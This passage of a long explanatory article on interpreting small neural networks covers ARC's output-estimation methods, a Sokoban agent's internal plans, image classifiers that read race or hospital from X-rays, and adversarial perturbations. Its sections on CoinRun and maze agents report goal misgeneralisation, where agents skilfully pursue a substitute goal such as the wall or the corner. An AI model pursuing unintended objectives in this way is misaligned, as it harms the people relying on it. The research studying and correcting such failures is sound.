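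Søgaard hypothesises that no small model has an opaque mechanism. The network is also a better candidate for a counterexample than Thompson's circuit, because its parameters are the whole system. Even by a looser standard than ARC's, nobody can yet explain how most of its units contribute to the answer. Someone could still find an explanation, however, and a network of this size isn't small by Søgaard's measure.

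### Random networks are easier

In May 2026, ARC's researchers beat sampling on much larger but untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), layered networks in which each layer has its own weights. They set the weights at random and estimated each network's average output over random inputs.

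Cumulant propagation estimates the network's average output without running the network on any inputs. It starts with a description of how the inputs are distributed and calculates roughly how each layer changes that distribution. The description consists of numbers called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones measure how much the units vary, separately and together. Higher-order cumulants measure departures from a bell curve and are zero if there are none.

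The average output of a single ReLU unit is easy to calculate. If the unit's total input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this average from 10,000 samples would give a standard error of about 0.006.

In a real network the totals only approximately follow a bell curve, but the approximation improves as the layers get wider. Each unit adds up contributions from every unit in the previous layer, and when the weights are random no single contribution dominates. The covariances between units are also small, and they shrink as the width grows. For a network with n units per layer, the mean squared error of a method that tracks cumulants up to order K falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ.

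Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a strict enough accuracy target, their best method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to n. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, which exclude ReLU, but the method also worked with ReLU in experiments. On networks with 256 units per layer, it beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the version that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method often takes longer to run than sampling because ARC has not seriously tried to optimise the code for hardware.

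ARC can beat sampling on a random network with four hidden layers and 327,680 parameters but not on a trained one with 432, so the number of parameters can't be the main difficulty. The weights in a random network have no particular relation to one another, so a rough statistical description loses little. Training adjusts the weights together. Units 2 and 4 can track a maximum only because their weights fit each other, and a description made of averages and low-order corrections can easily lose such details.

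The 432-parameter network is narrow, with 16 units, and applies its weights ten times in a row. Nobody knows whether mechanistic methods can match sampling when the width is small and fixed or the number of layers is very large, even for random networks.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so a method that works at the start might extend to trained networks if it could update its explanation after each training step. ARC suspects the method will need extra "advice" about which departures from a bell curve have become important, and expects this part to be much harder.

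### The contest and the open challenge

ARC and AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning contests, launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge in May 2026 to improve ARC's methods for random networks. Entrants wrote programs that estimate a random network's average outputs from its weights, within a fixed limit on computation. They could use any method, including sampling.

The Phase 1 networks were 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), one participant's review of the published entries, attributes the weakness of the cumulant methods to depth, because small errors in the estimated averages accumulated over all 32 layers. The gain from ARC's third-order method fell from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at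 32. The review does not cover the entrants at the top of the leaderboard, who had published nothing.

For Phase 2, which closed on 17 October 2026, the organisers made the networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep to give cumulant methods a better chance. A program that wins on accuracy could itself be hard to explain. The organisers also offered a separate prize for ideas, and ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) state that ARC is less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants or opaque code written by language models.

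None of this involves trained networks, and nobody appears to have met the AlgZoo challenge. When ARC announced the contest, four months after releasing the 432-parameter network, it still called good estimation methods for trained networks challenging "even for tiny models". In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director distinguishes two assumptions behind this research. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation. The director thinks this very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising result of this kind. The second, which the director thinks is less than 50% likely, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was.

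## Game agents that walk in circles or head for the wrong place

The 432-parameter network gives one answer per list, which anyone can check immediately. A game-playing agent makes dozens of moves before it wins or loses, so a move that looks pointless may be useful later. One agent sometimes walks in circles before it starts on a puzzle. Others play skilfully but head for the wrong place after something in the game has moved. These agents' networks have roughly one to five million parameters, so they count as simple only because each plays a single small game.

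### Pacing before a puzzle

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target square. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. For *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained a network on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes on a 10-by-10 grid. They followed a design by Guez and co-authors, who argued in 2019 that networks of this kind seem to plan.

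The network has 1.29 million parameters and, like the 432-parameter network, is recurrent, so it has a memory. It runs through its three layers three times before each move. Training lasted 2 billion moves. The agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target, and lost 0.1 for every move. Like the Q-learning behind the pricing tables, the training method gave the agent no model of the game and no procedure for looking ahead.

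The trained network solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of a harder set. A network with no memory and more than twice as many parameters solved 97.9% and 59.4%.

On some levels the agent walks in a loop and returns to its starting square without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that the loop gave the network time to compute its next moves. Otherwise the loop looks like a mistake, since every move lowers the score and the board ends up unchanged.

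The researchers first tested whether extra time helps by making the agent stand still at the start of a level while the network kept processing the same picture. With six of these "thinking steps", the agent solved an extra 4.7% of levels, and with 16 the gain was slightly smaller. The benefit was greatest on levels with long solutions, and on levels where an early push earns a quick point but spoils the rest of the level. On one level, the network without thinking steps began by pushing a box one square to the right, which later left another box with no way to its target. After six thinking steps, it moved a different box first and solved the level. More steps do not always help, though, as the network solved one larger level with up to 16 thinking steps but failed with 32 or more.

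The researchers then compared standing still with pacing. They recorded 13,702 loops on the medium-difficulty levels, most of which began within the first five moves. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of these early loops. In another test, when the agent was about to start a loop, they made it stand still for as many moves as the loop would have taken. In at least 60% of cases, its next 30 moves were the same as they would have been after the loop. A typical solution is 30 moves long, so standing still mostly has the same effect as pacing.

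These tests are good evidence that pacing gives the network time it can use, but weaker evidence that the network paces in order to get that time. Taufeeque and colleagues note that the network with no memory almost never loops, so training was long enough to remove harmful loops. But a loop traps a network with no memory forever, while it lowers the recurrent network's score by only a few tenths of a point. They also trained a probe, a simple formula for reading a fact from a network's internal activity, to detect whether the agent was pacing. The probe did badly, so they concluded that the network does not represent whether it is in a loop.

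A simpler explanation is that the network has to output a move even while its plan is still changing. On a test level with two equally good routes, the agent took three steps towards one, turned round and took the other. Loops could arise in the same way, with no internal decision to pause.

### How the network stores and extends a plan

The 2024 study had found that other probes could read the boxes' future moves from the network's activity, and that editing this activity changed the moves. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then explained much of how the network builds the plan.

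The network's state consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers that matches the board. The researchers inspected all of them and concluded that 59, which they called path channels, store future moves. In a channel for pushing right, a high number on a square means a box on that square will later go right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover moves further ahead. If one box must cross a square going right and another must later cross it going down, the network can store both pushes.

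Small grids of weights, called kernels, update the numbers on each square using those on nearby squares. Suppose a box is three squares to the left of its target, with clear floor between them. In an idealised version of the mechanism, the network first marks "push right" on the box's square and on the square just before the target. One kernel extends the path forwards from the box and another extends it backwards from the target, until the two ends meet. Other kernels let a path turn a corner, but their weights are smaller, so paths run straight where possible.

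Walls produce negative numbers, which stop a path from growing through the walls. The negative numbers can also spread back along the path and erase it, which leaves room for another route. If two routes leave the same square in different directions, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger one remains.

Several interventions support this account:

- When the researchers erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier moves, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%, while erasing 37 path channels chosen at random reduced it by 41.3%.
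- Editing the channels for box and agent movements made the agent take a different move in 88.1% of cases.
- Changing the negative numbers to positive ones stopped the network from abandoning a path in 85.1% of cases for the long-range channels, but in only 48.9% for the short-range ones.

The researchers also used this account to find a repair for boards much larger than those in training, where the marks faded before the two ends of a path could meet. They multiplied the weights that maintain the network's state by 1.2. The network could then solve zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares, whereas before it had failed on any larger than 15 by 15. They also found the same main structures in four more networks that they trained from different random starts.

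The reverse-engineering is only partial. The researchers could not find a clear meaning for 21 of the 96 channels. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, which saves walking, but they can't explain how or when it switches. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, can also change which plan it follows for no apparent reason. As with the card-shuffling networks, the parts that seem clear may need revision.

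### The coin at the end of the level

The Sokoban agent's odd habit mostly helps it, but *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents whose habits helped in training and hurt their performance afterwards. One played CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent started at the left of each level, and the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, then moved the coin to random places.

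The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills under a distribution shift but seems to use them to pursue something other than what the reward was meant to encourage. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or dies.

The CoinRun agent's failure rate is harder to measure, because anything that runs to the right will hit many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that chose at random between running right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%, so most of the agent's successes may have been accidents. Armstrong and colleagues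 attribute the small difference to the agent's skill at avoiding hazards. They also show it jumping endlessly against the end wall with the coin in view behind it.

Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, an agent that treats the coin as invisible. Their trained agent missed the coin less often than this baseline did, so the coin may have had some influence on the trained agent's behaviour.

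The agent could not have learned the difference between going right and getting the coin, because both led to the same reward on every training level. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for it much more reliably. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that scattering the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere.

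The agent may have learned either to go right or to head for the end wall. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and every time it went through and kept going right.

The training method also produces a critic, a part of the network that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall and did not clearly depend on whether a coin was visible. The critic had therefore learned a different substitute for the coin than the part of the network that chose the moves.

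### The cheese in the corner

Langosco and colleagues found the same problem in a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese. An agent trained with the cheese always in the top right corner still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. They also trained agents with the cheese placed at random in regions of different sizes around that corner. The larger the region, the more often the agent found cheese in other parts of the maze, but the training location had some influence on where the agent went until the region was quite large.

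In two variants, the substitute goal was a colour or an object rather than a place. The researchers trained one agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had mostly learned to pursue the colour. Another agent trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. It earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. When keys outnumbered chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it could never use.

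*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proved that ordinary training allows this kind of failure if it rarely includes levels where the two goals call for different behaviour. Suppose the best possible score on any level is 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in one level out of 1,000. An agent that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.001 on average, so training that stops within 0.001 of the best average score can end with that agent. The theorem does not show how often this happens.

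Their remedy is to keep choosing training levels with high regret, which is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score on a level. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is far from the corner, so training concentrates on those levels. In their experiments this worked better than ordinary training, though some agents still learned the wrong goal. The method also needs a reward that is correct on the unusual levels, which designers may not have.

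### Steering the mouse

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside one of Langosco's maze agents, a network with 3.5 million parameters. In training, the cheese had always been within the 5 by 5 squares in the top right corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,000 test mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some point. Agents trained with the cheese in a region only one or two squares across did not pursue cheese outside the 5 by 5 corner.

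The researchers used a formula based on three distances to predict which way the agent would go. It was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close. The straight-line distance seemed to matter as well as the number of steps, even though the agent can't walk through walls.

Mini and colleagues found that the activity of 11 of the 128 channels halfway through the network tracked the position of the cheese. They then replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the split changed in 40% of mazes when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mainly the cheese's position, but apparently other information too.

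The researchers could also steer the agent without retraining it. When they set a single number in one of these channels, out of 32,768 at that stage of the network, to a high value, the agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the matching part of the maze. The agent was harder to steer to squares far from the route to the top right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, but moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find.

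The researchers also tried editing the whole layer at once. They recorded its activity with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted the difference while the agent played. The agent then often behaved as if there were no cheese. Adding the difference did not make it seek cheese more. A similar edit for the top right corner had an effect only when they added it. They had expected the two edits to interfere, but both worked at once. They could therefore control much of the behaviour without fully understanding the mechanism.

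### Predicting the wrong goal in advance

More recently, researchers have tried to predict an agent's choices from its training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. They trained 96 of the agents again on a new target, which sometimes shared a colour or shape with the first. They then put every agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs.

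The agents' choices between two unfamiliar objects were mostly consistent, although they had not been trained to make such choices. Brown and Young could give each object a single score for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs they had held back. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of Langosco's result with the yellow gem. Preferences from the first round often lasted through the second.

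Brown and Young also built a small model of how these preferences change during training, which predicted agents' choices from their training histories alone. It worked for agents with two rounds of training, even though they had fitted it only to agents with one. The predictions were not perfect, and all the agents used the same kind of network and training method. The model has only 57 settings for the whole collection of agents, while each agent's network has 4.8 million parameters. Researchers can apparently forecast some of these mistakes without reverse-engineering any of the networks.

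A designer can also choose a policy that people can read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent trained in a small grid world where the goal was always in the top right corner. Its policy was a decision tree, and people could see from the tree, before any test, that the agent had not learned to look for the goal. When the goal or the lava on the grid moved, the agent got stuck.

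### Whether "plan" and "goal" explain anything

The case for the word "plan" is fairly strong in Sokoban, because it refers to identifiable marks in the network's path channels. These marks appear before the moves and predict them, and editing the marks changes the moves. In 2025 Taufeeque and colleagues went further and called the network a mesa-optimiser, a term from 2019 for a learned system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. They argue that the marks also roughly measure how good each move is.

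But some of what looks like reasoning is a side effect of how the marks spread. The network usually picks the shorter of two routes, as a planner that loses points for every move should, because the two ends of a shorter route usually meet sooner. The path channels do not store a route's length. The researchers showed this by starting the network with two half-drawn routes, one of 13 moves and one of 7, each two squares from completion. The network took the longer one, whereas a network that compared plans and chose the shortest would have taken the other. The 2024 study also found no sign that the network holds several complete plans at once and assigns a value to each.

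"Goal" is harder to defend as an explanation. Its supporters can say that it leads to useful predictions, such as that the CoinRun agent would carry on through the wall, and that it identifies a particular danger. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong thing can do more harm than one that breaks down. Sceptics can reply that "run right and jump over hazards" describes the same behaviour without mentioning a goal. Mini and colleagues say that the maze agent has several goals that depend on context. With enough contexts, that description could fit almost any behaviour, and predictions based on their three distances were still wrong for more than one maze in six.

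Langosco and colleagues defined an agent as goal-directed if its moves are more probable under a range of possible goals than under a range of fixed rules with no goal. They tested this definition on scripted movements in a small grid world. They calculated a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 0.07 for one that mostly wandered at random.

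The definition of goal misgeneralisation also requires a low reward, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that it never specifies how low. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger games, and its result depends on which rules it considers. In the grid world, the fixed rules could respond only to the type of square directly ahead. A rule that also used the agent's position could have sent the agent to the old corner every time without the agent having a goal.

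## Image classifiers that use signals people cannot see

The coin and the cheese were visible in the game, so researchers could move them to find out what an agent was following. Some image classifiers depend on signals that people can't see. For example, ordinary image networks can identify a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray, which radiologists cannot do. These classifiers are simple only in the sense that each has one narrow task. DenseNet-121, a standard network in this research, has about seven million parameters.

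### Race in X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict from chest X-rays whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. They used three collections with a total of about 680,000 images of 209,000 patients. They treated race as a social category, not a biological one, and left out groups that were too small or that the hospitals had recorded inconsistently.

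They measured success by the AUC (area under the curve), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. An AUC of 0.97 for Black patients means that the network gives a randomly chosen Black patient's image a higher score than a randomly chosen other patient's image 97% of the time. The networks scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on new images from the collection they had trained on, and between 0.96 and 0.98 on the other two collections. Other networks reached 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* later reported 0.95 on mammograms.

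Radiologists had widely assumed that nobody could read race from these images. *Reading Race* (2021), an early version of the work, explained that if a diagnostic network misclassified all Black patients, radiologists who had only the same images could not tell.

Gichoya and colleagues first checked whether traits that doctors already knew about could explain the result. They trained classifiers on those traits alone, without the images:

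| Information | Highest AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnosed diseases | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diseases and body build | 0.65 |

None came close to the networks. The networks also predicted race just as well in patients whose X-rays showed no disease. Black patients have denser bones on average, but clipping the brightest parts of the images, where bone appears, left the AUC at about 0.95. However, a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases had an AUC of only 0.75. This could mean that disease matters more than the other tests suggest, or only that balancing the data left fewer images to learn from.

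The researchers then damaged the images to see when the signal would disappear. A low-pass filter removes fine detail and keeps broad shapes, while a high-pass filter removes broad shapes and keeps fine detail. The networks still predicted race well after considerable filtering of either kind, including high-pass filtering so strong that the radiologists on the team could not tell that the picture was an X-ray. Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels kept the AUC above 0.95, and even images of 4 by 4 pixels gave results better than chance. Adding noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72.

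Cropping did not locate the signal either. Gichoya and colleagues divided each image into nine squares and found that removing any one of them made little difference. In most cases, a single square worked almost as well as the whole image. Networks did better with the area outside the lungs than with the lungs alone, and best with both. The researchers concluded that they could not isolate any image feature responsible for the result.

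### Machine settings and patient position

Hospitals do not take all X-rays in the same way, and the differences may be related to race. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, reduced 298,827 X-rays to counts of the pixels at each brightness level, which removes every shape. Their best classifier still predicted self-reported race from these counts with an AUC of 0.77, though most of the others scored below 0.70. Brightness depends partly on the machine's settings and partly on the patient's build, so this result alone does not show which matters.

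They then used only images from one model of X-ray machine. A network given the full images scored 0.99, and it scored the same when they also fixed the machine's voltage and exposure, so the network can't depend on those settings. Gichoya and colleagues had likewise found that the signal remained when all the images came from one type of equipment or one hospital.

The patient's position may matter more. X-rays can pass through the chest from front to back or from back to front, and patients who are too ill to stand usually get front-to-back images. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite a 2024 study by Lotter as evidence that technical factors such as view position contribute heavily to race prediction. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, conclude that networks distinguish racial groups by how hospitals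 took the images and not by anatomy. Their evidence comes from a system that uses language models to propose differences between two sets of X-rays and then ranks the proposals. On sets with a known difference, its top-ranked proposal was correct 47% of the time. The system can suggest what a classifier might use, but a classifier may not depend on every difference between two sets of images.

Acquisition settings probably account for some of the effect, but nobody has shown that they account for most of it. Voltage and exposure seem to account for almost none of it.

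Researchers have come closer to an answer with heart scans. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues, 2025) used MRI scans of 218 Black and 218 White volunteers, matched by age and sex and all scanned on the same machine. A network distinguished the two groups with 95.9% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 55.4%, barely better than guessing, when the images were cropped tightly around the heart, but was still 91.3% when only the heart was blurred. Most of the signal was therefore outside the heart, perhaps in the fat under the skin and in faint copies of it that the scanner produces. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that race predictions from ultrasound videos of the heart were less accurate and transferred poorly between hospitals. These predictions seemed to come from other traits that differed between the groups.

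### Containing a signal and using it

A network that can be trained to predict race may not use race when it is trained to diagnose disease. Sutariya and Petersen trained a network only on diagnoses, froze it, and trained a probe to read race from its internal activity. The probe's AUC was 0.64, far below that of networks trained on race from the start. They also cite work by Glocker and co-authors, who found about as much racial information in X-ray networks trained to detect a single disease as in a network trained on everyday photographs. This suggests that learning to diagnose disease had added little of that information.

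Gichoya and colleagues wrote that diagnostic networks "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different groups. They did not test this themselves but relied on earlier work by Seyyed-Kalantari and co-authors, who found that X-ray classifiers missed disease more often in Black patients. According to Sutariya and Petersen, such gaps tend to disappear once researchers allow for differences in age, sex and disease between the groups. The gaps can still harm patients, but they are not proof that a classifier uses race.

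Sutariya and Petersen also tried to remove the signal by cropping each X-ray to a box around the lungs. At a hospital that had supplied no training images, cropping reduced the AUC for predicting race from 0.62 to 0.59 and barely affected diagnosis. On new images from the original hospital, it affected neither.

### Hospitals, beer and beans

In other cases researchers did find out what a classifier was using. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The network trained on images from both had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those institutions, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana University's hospitals.

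About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed signs of pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the NIH. A program that ignored the X-rays and ranked patients only by hospital would have scored 0.861. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the images from each. Within each hospital, where knowing the source of the image doesn't help, the pneumonia network scored only 0.805 and 0.733.

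Zech and colleagues tested the explanation by training networks on sets of images that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital, with an overall rate of 5%:

| Mount Sinai rate | NIH rate | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network appeared to perform and the worse it did elsewhere. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and got the predicted result. The Indiana figures are imprecise, though, since only 39 of the X-rays from there showed pneumonia.

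Finding the shortcut did not fully explain how the network identified the hospital. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but the network didn't need it, since most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. A network could also tell images from Mount Sinai's emergency department apart from those from its inpatient wards without a mistake. The researchers later looked through the images by hand and found that the two places used machines from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed, which people could easily have seen but nobody had looked for.

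A 2024 study by Hill and co-authors shows that a successful prediction may mean little. Dartmouth Health, whose researchers led the work, says they trained networks on knee X-rays from a large arthritis study to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. The networks had AUCs of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, which ZME Science incorrectly reports as accuracies of 63% and 73%. An AUC of 0.63 means that, given a randomly chosen patient who avoids beans and another who eats them, the network ranks the two correctly 63% of the time.

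A person's knee does not show whether they eat beans. Hill and co-authors traced the result to confounding variables, which are related to both the image and the answer. For example, if one clinic's patients eat more beans and its machine produces slightly different images, a network that detects the machine can predict diet better than chance. The study involved several such variables, and the researchers could not simply adjust the images to remove them. If they had trained the same networks to predict an unknown disease, they might have mistakenly reported a medical discovery.

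### Small changes that add up

People can also create signals that they cannot see. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input designed to make a classifier give a wrong answer. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* notes that changing a single pixel is sometimes enough. In a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, anyone can calculate the perturbation's effect exactly.

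Take a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 in all, with brightness running from 0 for black to 1 for white. The classifier answers "seven" if its score is above zero and "three" if it is below. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.1, ignoring their signs. To raise the score as much as possible, an attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.1 and darkens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change then pushes the score in the same direction, and the total is

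784 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 7.84

This ignores that a black pixel can't get darker. If the classifier turns scores into probabilities in the usual way, moving the score from −3.92 to 3.92 raises the probability of "seven" from about 2% to about 98%.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of exactly 0.1 and the attacker chooses each direction by tossing a coin, the score typically moves by only

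√784 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.28

The worst direction is therefore 28 times as effective as a random one. This ratio is the square root of the number of pixels, so it rises to 224 for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for medical classifiers. A classifier can thus be reliable on noisy pictures and still fail on a picture that someone has deliberately altered by the same amount.

### Why networks are vulnerable

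Goodfellow and co-authors argued in 2014 that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen. A ReLU network is linear until a unit switches on or off, and a small perturbation may switch few units. They calculated whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the error, then changed every pixel by a fixed amount in that direction. This single step fooled many networks. On a linear classifier that told threes from sevens, changing each pixel by 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

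Near-linearity explains how tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large effect, but it doesn't explain why networks have weights that make this easy. A shift of 7.84 would not change the classifier's answer if ordinary pictures scored 50 or −50. Larger pictures can also have larger scores before any change, so having more pixels does not by itself make a classifier fragile.

Ilyas and co-authors proposed in 2019 that the weights are there because they help the network classify images. In their view, images contain many faint patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the right answer. A small change to an image can reverse these patterns. Training rewards the use of any pattern that improves accuracy, so networks learn to use them, and an adversarial perturbation replaces the patterns of one class with those of another.

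They tested this with deliberately mislabelled images:

1. They trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes, such as cats, dogs and ships.
2. They altered each training photograph slightly until the network put it in a different class, chosen at random. A photograph of a dog might become a "cat", although a person would still see a dog.
3. They labelled each altered photograph with the new class, so that to a person nearly all the labels looked wrong.
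4. They trained a second network on these photographs alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

The second network got 63% of the test photographs right, compared with 10% for guessing. It had never seen a normal-looking cat with the label "cat", so it must have learned about cats from the perturbations. In a harder version, the researchers gave each class the label of the next one on the list. A network that learned from the visible objects would have got every test photograph wrong, but the second network still got 44% right.

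The experiment shows that perturbations can carry real information about a class, but not that they always do. Later in 2019, Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fooled a network, but a second network learned nothing useful from them. Some adversarial perturbations therefore seem to exploit fragile but real patterns, while others exploit quirks of a particular network.

More recently, researchers have looked for a cause in how networks store information. A network can represent more features than it has units by letting the features overlap, which is called superposition. Suppose it stores three features in two units, as directions 120 degrees apart. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so reducing one feature by 1 raises the reading for each of the other two by 0.5. An attacker can combine many such side effects to produce a strong reading for something that is not in the image.

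Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that in very small networks, reducing superposition (the overlapping storage of features) made the networks harder to fool, and training them to resist perturbations reduced superposition. They tested only the second effect in an ordinary image network, and the evidence there is weaker because such training also changes other things. Stevinson and co-authors (2025) could predict which perturbations would fool a network from how it had arranged its features. Superposition may help explain perturbations that carry no real information about the class, but it is compatible with the 2019 account, because a network can also store fragile patterns in superposition.

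Salvatore and co-authors (2026) offer a geometric explanation. The set of inputs that a network would confidently call a cat includes some that look like nothing to a person. This set extends in far more directions than the set of pictures that people would call cats, so almost any image is close to some part of it. Across 18 networks, those that were harder to fool tended to have sets with fewer dimensions. This explanation describes the vulnerability well but leaves open why training produces such large sets, and no single account explains all the results.

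### What heat maps show

A heat map colours each part of an image according to how much it seems to have influenced a classifier's answer. The simplest kind calculates how much a slight change to each pixel on its own would change the score, which is the same calculation an adversarial attack uses. For the linear classifier, the results are the weights, so every image gets the same map. Other kinds use activity deep inside the network and produce a coarser map, often a grid of 7 by 7 regions.

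Heat maps can point researchers to an unexpected signal, as they did with the metal token in Zech's X-rays. In Lee's heart scans, only 6% of the maps were strongest over the heart, while 42% were strongest over other parts of the body and 50% over image artefacts such as echoes of the skin. Cropping and blurring then confirmed that the heart mattered little.

The heat maps for the hospital classifier could also have misled someone who relied on them alone. So many regions contributed that Zech and colleagues had to subtract the average from each map to make the strongest ones stand out. On average, 36 of the 49 regions could each identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. A person who saw only the token highlighted might have covered it and thought the problem was solved. When Gichoya and colleagues covered the regions that heat maps had marked as important for predicting race, the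 predictions got worse, but the AUC stayed at 0.67 or above.

A heat map can also mark the correct part of an image when the classifier is relying on a shortcut. *Mask of Truth* (2025) tested classifiers after hiding different parts of medical images. Their accuracy on glaucoma, an eye disease, showed no sign of a shortcut, but the study warns that a classifier can depend on the correct region of the eye and still use the wrong feature in it. The bean and beer networks also produced heat maps, although no region of a knee could have been correct.

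Some heat maps show little about the trained network. In 2018, Adebayo and co-authors erased what networks had learned by replacing their trained parameters with random numbers. Several kinds of heat map changed as expected, but others looked much the same as before. Those maps mostly traced the edges in the picture, so they would look convincing whatever the network had learned.

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, point out that even an accurate heat map shows where a signal is but not what it is. A bright patch over the lung could mark a difference in texture, shape, size or brightness. They trained an image generator to reproduce medical pictures while preserving a classifier's answers. They then changed one attribute of a picture at a time and kept the attributes that moved the classifier's score most. A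 panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists examined the altered pictures and tried to name what had changed.

The panel recognised known signs of disease, such as an enlarged heart. It also found that a classifier for abnormal chest X-rays responded to underexposed images, and that one that used photographs of eyes to detect low haemoglobin responded to eye make-up. Lang and colleagues treat these findings as hypotheses because the method does not establish causes. The method also works only for signals that the generator can separate and that people can recognise when exaggerated.

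### Undiscovered or indescribable

The race signal in chest X-rays may have a description that nobody has found yet, or it may have no description short enough for a person to use. The filtering and cropping tests can't distinguish between these possibilities, because they would fail in much the same way if the network combined many ordinary clues.

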